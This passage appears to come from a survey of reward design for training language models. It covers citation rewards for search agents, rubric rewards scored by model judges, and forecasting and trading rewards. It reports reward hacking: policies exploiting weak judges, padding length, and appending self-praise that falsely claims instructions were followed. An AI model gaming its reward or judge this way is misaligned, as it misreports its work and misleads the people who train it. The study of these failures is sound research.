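In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a citation reward on agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. A question might ask which university the writer of a prize-winning novel attended. A language model first breaks the question into smaller claims: a certain novel won the prize, a certain person wrote it, and that person attended a certain university. A claim counts only if the agent names everyone and everything in it, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported claims.

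The share of claims that count, *C*, enters the reward only if the final answer is correct:

$$R = O\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}}\right)$$

*O* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *C*_max is the highest share among the rollouts for that question. A correct rollout that establishes two of three claims receives a reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 if the best rollout establishes all three.

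The researchers trained two Qwen models and tested them on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The table gives the agents' accuracy when they could use twice as much text as in training.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 14.1% | 20.5% |
| Then rewards for the answer | 14.7% | 18.9% |
| Then rewards for the answer and citations | 17.5% | 24.8% |

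Agents rewarded only for the answer learned to settle on a candidate that fitted the last few clues without checking the others. On questions that all three versions of the larger model solved, the answer-only version established an average of 4.0 out of 10.1 claims, compared with 4.5 before reinforcement learning and 5.2 with the citation reward.

Two further tests show how this reward can go wrong. Without the requirement that claims connect to the answer, the smaller model scored 15.1%, because it learned to support isolated claims about irrelevant people and things. Rewarding citations in wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered accuracy to 13.3%, below the starting point. Someone training without an answer key could not restrict the reward to correct answers, and so would face this problem throughout training. The judge agreed with humans on 95.1% of 164 claims, but those claims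 came from only ten rollouts by a model that had not yet trained against it.

*AttriCite* (2026) uses the citations in published papers as an answer key. Its agent reads a passage and earns a reward only for finding the paper that the passage cites. The check is exact, but another paper might support the passage equally well, and the cited paper might be a poor source.

### A well-cited claim that is wrong

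Suppose a healthy 65-year-old woman asks whether to start combined hormone therapy to protect her heart. A model answers that hormone therapy after menopause substantially lowers the risk of coronary heart disease, and cites a 1991 review of observational studies. The review did reach this conclusion. But the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, reported in 2002 that women who took oestrogen plus progestin had more coronary heart disease than women who took a placebo. In the earlier studies, women who chose hormone therapy tended to be healthier to begin with.

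The claim would get a full score on a citation check because the review exists and supports it. It could also meet most of FaithMed's criteria. The model can formulate a precise question, search for exactly that topic, report the review accurately, note that its participants resemble the patient, and mention a trade-off such as the risk of breast cancer. One criterion covers conflicting evidence, but only among passages the model has retrieved. None of the 15 criteria requires a search for evidence against the answer.

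The other methods could catch the mistake. Veri-R1's reward would penalize the answer if the annotators had included the trial in the gold evidence, and FaithMed's outcome reward would do so if the answer didn't match an exam key. A verifier that runs its own searches might find the trial, depending on its query and the documents it can search.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should point out contradictions instead of glossing over them. A trainer could reward searches for contrary evidence, but a policy might learn to run a cursory search and report that it found nothing. The verifier couldn't distinguish this from a careful search that found nothing without information about what a good search would have found.

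## Experiments scored by judges: rubrics as rewards

A medical answer can cite its sources accurately and still omit a warning or miss what the patient wanted to know. To reward qualities such as completeness and relevance, trainers can write a rubric for each question and have a judge apply it to every rollout. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational assessment, where rubrics turn a general impression of quality into separate criteria that different markers can apply consistently.

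Most experiments with rubric rewards also use judges to measure the results, so a judge's errors can distort both the training and the conclusions.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should contain and negative for a fault. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each criterion describes the response. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows:

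$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w*_k is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A response earns credit for each desired property it has and for each fault it avoids.

Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol is safe. The rubric gives 5 points for the maximum daily dose, 3 for the early signs of an overdose, and −2 for unrelated material, which is scored as 2 points for leaving it out. A response that gives the dose, omits the signs and stays on topic earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A second response that adds the signs but also some unrelated material earns (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. Training would favour the second response, even if a reader preferred the first.

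HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for faults and divides the result by the total positive points available. The two responses would score 5/8 and 6/8 under this formula. GRPO would treat both formulas alike because, for any one question, they differ only by a constant shift and a rescaling, which GRPO's normalization removes.

### Rubrics as Rewards

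Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each question, language models used a reference answer to write a rubric. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The essential criteria are that the response uses the correct formula and recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours.

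The researchers compared three versions of the reward:

- In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the weights (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for an avoided pitfall).
- In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.
- In the predefined version, every question has the same generic criteria, such as being concise.

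The implicit version did best overall. Generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

At ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues reported that training with rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. The comparison was with a model trained on ratings that a judge gave without a rubric or reference answer. A 31% relative gain would raise a HealthBench score of 20 to 26.2. The rubric-trained model had only a small lead over a model trained on ratings against a reference answer.

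The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent than the HealthBench result because GPQA-Diamond questions have an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final responses, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what that judge scores highly.

A smaller experiment shows how much the reference answers contributed. It used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing.

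| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point difference between the first and last rows. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones, even though physicians had also written the test's rubrics.

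In a separate comparison, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which faults a policy will develop.

### Separating a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric

A rubric score can rise without better responses, either because the judge credits criteria that a response does not meet or because the rubric leaves out something important. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated these causes with two comparisons. To find the judge's mistakes, they had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubric to the same responses. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the panel compare responses both with and without the rubric.

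They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three members reject only the criterion with weight 3, the rate is 3/10.

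| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Exploitation rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, in medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not confined to small policies.

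The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If the policy stops improving, it earns fewer new correct credits, so a constant number of wrong ones makes up a larger share. HealthBench scores, graded by a different model, GPT-4.1, are better evidence of harm. With the weak judge, they rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, they reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level.

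The researchers used language models to classify 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a requirement with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different statement. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

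Policies can also learn to praise their own work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted a bonus for self-praise in a judge, and the policy's HealthBench score ended at 36.1, compared with 47.4 without the bonus.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) found similar behaviour without a planted bonus by counting features of the text. One policy trained on an earlier rubric reward ended 133 of 541 responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these claimed to have followed the instructions. The untrained policy added such endings to 10 responses, one of which made that claim. The trained policy also broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters. Ignoring the first line, last line and emphasis marks raised its measured accuracy by 12 points. Much of the damage therefore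 came from text it had added around the answer.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those from the same model before rubric training. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

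| Quality | Study's prompts, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. In the study's medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

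Longer responses contained more incorrect claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more penalties to the rubric would prevent the decline.

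The judges without the rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions favoured the original model's shorter responses. The instructions defined five qualities, including conciseness, and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The result was also weaker on HealthBench, where about 22.5% of the rubric weight concerned faults. On the 718 prompts where each set of judges had a clear preference, the judges without the rubric chose the original model 57% of the time.

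In the study, a stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### A measure that needs no judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how probable the policy found those responses with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is the average difference over *n* responses:

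$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_{\text{without}}(o_i) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o_i)\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of response *o*_i. If a response averages −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the difference is −0.3. A difference closer to zero means the policy is more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write if it could read the rubric.

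The rubric-prompted responses make a useful target because they were good even before training. The initial policy scored 0.75 from the panel on medical questions when it could read the rubric. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 when it couldn't.

In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The timing of the peaks is better evidence that the measure works than the correlations between the gap and the panel's score within each run, which ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, because any two measures that rise over most of a run will correlate strongly.

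The measure still depends on the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but judges without the rubric rated the resulting medical policy worse than the original.

### Attempted repairs

**Updating the rubric.** A criterion that every rollout meets no longer distinguishes between them. *RARE* (2026) tested revised rubrics for three types of video script by continuing training from the same checkpoint for 20 steps with either the original or the revised rubric. The revised rubrics led to higher scores on fixed evaluation metrics for all three types. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria during training, and its results suggest that both the order of the changes and the final rubric matter.

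Updating the criteria during training adds some model calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes an earlier method, OnlineRubrics, in which an outside model does the updating. With this method, a batch of eight questions with four rollouts each needs 40 calls instead of 32.

**Hiding some criteria.** *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead left the rubric unchanged but ignored a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each step. It scored all rollouts for a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

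GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on separate questions. Without dropout, the score Claude gave an eight-billion-parameter policy on the hardest HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. Over steps 400 to 600, 50% dropout raised the average score Claude gave by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science.

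Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy with dropout averaged 57.4% late in training, while the one without it had reached 67.5% at its peak. Stopping training at that peak would have helped more, but a trainer would need a trustworthy measure to know when to stop. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

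**Combining judges.** In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model five times, with the same rubrics but a different judge each time. The trained models scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25.7% before training. Averaging two judges' ratings gave 30.7%, less than the better of the two alone. The best score, 36.4%, came from an ensemble of two judges that gave more weight to confident ratings and ignored rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed. To ignore a rollout, the method replaces its reward with the average of the others, which makes its advantage zero.

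The same experiments show how strongly judges can reward length. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of responses reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4.2% before training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on a subset of HealthBench rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. Some of that rise may be due to fewer truncated responses. By taking the difficulty of each criterion into account, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) got typical responses that were 10.6% to 47.9% shorter than those from ordinary rubric training.

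*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used about 100 expert-graded examples to build a rubric for judging rewritten search queries. The experts explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as preserving the user's intent. The reward combined this rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

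With the rubric in the reward, the answer was among the top three passages for 74.0% of questions. With the automatic search measure alone, the figure was 71.9%, no better than searching with the original question. Two judges that were not used in training and did not see the rubric also rated the answers produced with the rubric reward slightly higher. The search measure needs no judge but relies on known answers, so the experiment does not show that the rubric would work without known answers.

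In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts directly rated machine-written rubrics for 60 tasks on relevance, lack of overlap and completeness. These rubrics scored 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for expert-designed ones. The machine-written rubrics sometimes missed unusual situations, such as a website that limits how often a program can visit.

**Checking criteria with programs.** Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, limited the judge's role in tasks that combine images and text. If a criterion concerns a number, a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares it with the correct value. A judge handles the remaining criteria. A response that fails any essential criterion earns zero. In the paracetamol example, if the criterion about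 early signs of an overdose were essential, the first response would earn 0 instead of 0.7.

The researchers at Huawei trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and tested it on 15 benchmarks, most of which have short answers. Its average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary RLVR. For both methods, they reported scores from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

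They also tested the scoring model on responses designed to fool it. With the program check, it wrongly credited 18.0% of the criteria, compared with 21.2% without the check. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only those would not have revealed the difference.

### What human graders add

A judge-scored experiment measures whether responses improved by the standards of a particular judge and rubric. If the grading judge shares the training judge's mistakes, higher scores don't show that the responses became more accurate or useful. Grading with a model from another family reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and a stronger judge applying the same rubric still won't assess qualities the rubric omits. Scores can also change when the same judge grades the same responses again. In *RAR^2* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded 100 responses four times, and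 its total score changed for 24% of them.

Comparing judges with human experts avoids relying on another language model. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for about 3,200 verdicts each in medicine and science. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two training judges thus differed by only four to six points on fixed responses, although training results differed greatly between them.

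The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the credits counted as wrong for the judge may be the panel's mistakes. The experts marked responses by older GPT-4 models rather than by policies trained to satisfy a judge, so their verdicts do not establish how accurate the panel is on those policies' responses.

Human graders do not always agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had two physicians judge whether responses met each criterion, and their agreement score was 0.756 out of 1. On 52 cases from the English version, agreement was 0.728 between physicians and 0.667 to 0.674 between model graders and physicians.

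Whether a judge matches physicians also depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight models with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. No model matched physician agreement on all five tasks, and the strongest models disagreed with one another when scoring the same responses with the same rubric. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little. The paper recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

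People can't practically read every rollout, since one pass through Mahmoud and colleagues' medical questions, with 16 rollouts each, produces about 200,000 responses. Researchers instead ask people to compare small samples after training, without telling them which model wrote which response. *RAR^2* compared a reliability-aware rubric reward with Gunjal and colleagues' method. Experts preferred the new method's responses on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the older method's on 9. On 100 questions about professional work, the counts were 79 and 18. In a similar test in *DeepRubric*, three evaluators compared each of 30 pairs of research reports and generally preferred the DeepRubric model's reports to DR Tulu's, most clearly for factual support. These tests compare two trained systems, so they don't show whether either improved on its starting model.

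*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting point. A majority of its four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of pairs and the original in 13.3%. A majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of pairs and the original in 8.7%. The humans found many more ties, but when they had a preference, they favoured the trained policy about as often as the judges did. The annotators were not experts, so their preferences are weak evidence about mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

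## Experiments scored by later events: forecasts and markets

Forecasts and investments do not need a judge, because later events show how they turned out. A model that predicts an election cannot improve its score by writing persuasively. But the outcomes arrive late, each event happens only once, and the result depends partly on luck.

### How luck hides skill

Suppose a trader's choices beat the market by 0.5% on average, but the result of a single trade has a standard deviation of 5%. After *n* independent trades, the standard error of the average result is 5%/√*n*, which equals the trader's advantage when *n* is 100. Even then, a trader with no skill would have about a 16% chance of averaging 0.5% or more. The advantage equals two standard errors after 400 trades. Trades made at the same time tend to rise and fall together, so a real portfolio needs more than 400.

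This problem differs from random verifier error because the verifier records each gain or loss correctly. Comparable events can also be rare, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. A presidential election happens only every few years, in new circumstances each time, so a model has few similar cases to learn from.

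### Why honest forecasts score best

Most of the forecasting experiments use the Brier score as the reward. If a forecaster reports probability *p* and the outcome *y* is 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not), the loss is (*p* − *y*)², and the reward is minus that loss. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects to lose

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only if *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

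A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best score on average. The absolute difference between *p* and *y* is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1.0, so exaggerating would reduce the expected loss.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

If an event has a 70% chance, an exaggerated forecast of 1.0 scores better than an honest forecast of 0.7 seven times out of ten. The honest forecast still scores better on average, because the exaggerated one loses by a much larger margin the other three times. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that difference in margin, as the table shows for a group of two rollouts, one with each forecast.

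| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 1.0 | Advantage of 1.0, mean subtracted | Advantage of 1.0, also divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70%) | −0.09 | 0 | +0.045 | +1 |
| Does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −1 | −0.255 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.045 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the mean leaves a push toward the honest forecast. Dividing by σ reverses it.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed the effect on simulated questions with known probabilities, using a logarithmic score. With ordinary GRPO, forecasts went to the highest available probability whenever the true probability was above 50%, and to the lowest whenever it was below. The calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, was 0.239 with ordinary GRPO and 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, because it depends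 only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, normalized GRPO pulls the policy toward a distorted probability for outcome *k*,

$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where *q*(*k*) is the true probability, σ_k is the spread of the rollouts' scores if *k* happens, and ε is a small constant. If the forecasts for a yes-or-no question cluster around 0.7, their Brier scores vary less when the event happens than when it does not, in a ratio of about 0.6 to 1.4. If the true probability is also 0.7, the distorted target is about 0.84. The target keeps moving ahead of the forecasts as they rise, so they drift toward 1.

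### Keeping the answer out of the question

Trainers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events, but the answer may then leak to the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the model, whose original training data may contain the outcome, from leakage through its inputs, such as an article published after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that such leaks make reported results hard to trust, and that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting.

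Choosing only resolved questions can also reveal answers. For example, the question "Will the minister resign before the end of 2027?" has a final answer in mid-2026 only if the minister has already resigned, so every such question in a data set of questions resolved by then has the answer "yes".

Training only on events after the model's knowledge cut-off guards against leaks, but Lee and colleagues point out that all the examples then come from a short period. A model trained on events from an economic boom may forecast badly in a recession. One way to get more questions from a given period is to write them from news articles, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). Its instructions require short, unambiguous answers stated word for word in the article.

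### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date on which its market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a larger run, they added about 100,000 machine-generated questions.

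The forecast dates for the 1,265 test questions all fell after the last training question had resolved. The researchers kept only questions originally scheduled to close before they assembled the data, which avoids the problem with the minister. They also had OpenAI's o3 model flag news that should not have been available yet, and removed the affected questions. During training, the model saw each question only once, because repeated passes led it to learn the outcomes.

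With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, including some of exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division by σ reduced this to 7.9%, but some responses then switched languages or became gibberish. Penalizing such text made it less common. The best results came from ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by σ.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
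|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Training closed about 39% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. The trained model's lead over o1 is modest, and part of it may come from combining seven forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share on every test question, at the market price plus one cent. The trained model made $52 on an outlay of $433, compared with $39 for o1. The market was more accurate overall, but the model identified some of the market's pricing errors, almost all on questions priced between 40% and 60%. If the prices were roughly right and the bets independent, the total profit would have a standard deviation of about $14 (the square root of 1,265 × 0.151). The profit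 is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but the $13 lead over o1 could be. Both results are less certain than this calculation suggests, because bets on related questions are correlated.

### Different scores, different forecasters

All proper scoring rules reward honesty, but they penalize mistakes differently. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an event happens, the logarithmic loss is 2.3 after a forecast of 10% and 4.6 after a forecast of 1%. The Brier losses are 0.81 and 0.98, so the logarithmic score gives a forecaster much more reason to avoid the extremes.

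In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with five proper scoring rules, using the same 7,076 news questions each time and not dividing by σ. They tested each version on 965 other questions.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
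| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which emphasizes low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasizes probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who gave that figure every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. All five rewards helped, but calibration stayed almost as poor as before with Beta(8,8), which hardly distinguishes a forecast of 90% from one of 99%. The other four rewards differed little, and each of the five was tested in a single training run.

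*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to another model, Qwen3-32B, improving its Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error. The trained model outperformed a Qwen model about seven times larger.

### Market prices as labels

A trainer can also reward the policy for matching a market's price, which is available immediately and is less noisy than a single outcome. If the true probability is 70%, a single outcome typically misses it by 0.46 (the standard deviation), while a market price might miss it by 0.05. Averaging outcomes would take about 84 similar events to be as accurate.

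Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much randomness in outcomes hurts training. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. If the answer was 60, the label became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. A small Qwen model trained on the true answers got about 75% of the problems right. Trained on the random labels, it got about 65%, slightly less than the 67.5% it reached when rewarded only for the format of its answers.

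In another of Levy's experiments, models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. But in October 2026 Levy added a note saying that these experiments had divided rewards by their standard deviation, which weakens them as evidence against training on outcomes.

Training on market prices went better. The smallest model's cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement with the prices, fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the test measured agreement with the market, which Levy had trained the small model to achieve, rather than accuracy about events. Lee and colleagues recommend training on prices where similar events are rare and on outcomes where they are common. They also note that a model trained only on prices is unlikely to beat the market.

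### Waiting for the outcome

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided leaked outcomes by training models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening, the system used 72 websites to prepare 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would fall within a two-degree range. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. The system stored their responses, collected the outcomes a day later, computed the Brier rewards and updated the models.

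On average, 35.65% of the questions had no available outcome by then, and the system discarded them. That left roughly 2,600 labelled questions over the eight days of training. Han and colleagues trained three models, each with three to eight billion parameters, and tested every daily version on the same new set of 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day.

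The experiment shows only that rewards delayed by one day can work. All the test forecasts came from a single day, so the same chance events may have affected many of them. The models could visit betting sites, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to look up the odds. Han and colleagues leave the effect of such sites to future work.

### Several forecasts for one event

Ye and colleagues trained a model to forecast the same event on several dates, each time searching only news articles published by that date. Their method, AlphaBet, scores every forecast against the eventual outcome. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The test events came from March to May 2026.

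On 230 test events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of events where the model's top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. These Brier scores sum the squared errors for all outcomes, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions. Giving every option equal probability scored 0.771. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The betting crowd still forecast better than the trained model, which typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did, compared with about half before training.

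Training on one date per event gave a score of 0.668, so the extra dates helped, mostly with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The policy can learn from them how evidence changes over time. They supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks but still only 1,028 outcomes, so they cannot average out the luck in how an event ended.

According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful tournament systems have combined an off-the-shelf model with specialized information gathering. Ye and colleagues measured how much AlphaBet improved each part. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models found, then had several models forecast from each set. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, and it was still 0.035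 better without any articles. Most of the gain therefore came from turning information into probabilities, and much of that did not depend on the articles.

A separate comparison confirmed the problem with normalization. Dividing by σ worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores but left the accuracy of the top choice about the same.

### Trade-R1: rewarding a profit only if the reasoning holds up

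Market returns are noisier labels than most event outcomes, and they reward a decision instead of a stated probability. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the influence of luck by checking the reasoning behind each decision. It trains Qwen3-8B to choose Chinese shares from daily news and market data. The market reward *r* is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of the CSI 300 index, after trading costs.

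The input averages nearly 30,000 tokens, too long for a judge to check reliably. The system therefore finds every mention of the chosen shares and uses a second model to select the passages closest in meaning to the policy's response. A judge then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Factuality:** does the evidence support the reasoning?
- **Deduction:** does the decision follow from the reasoning?
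- **Consistency:** does the decision fit the evidence?

The overall consistency score, *s*, is their average. Selecting passages that resemble the response may leave out evidence against it, so a one-sided argument could still score well.

Sun and colleagues tested two ways of combining *s* with the return. The fixed reward is *r* + 2*s*, so better reasoning earns the same bonus whatever the market does. The dynamic reward is

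$$R = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The table compares them with plain multiplication, *r* × *s*, taking returns in percentage points.

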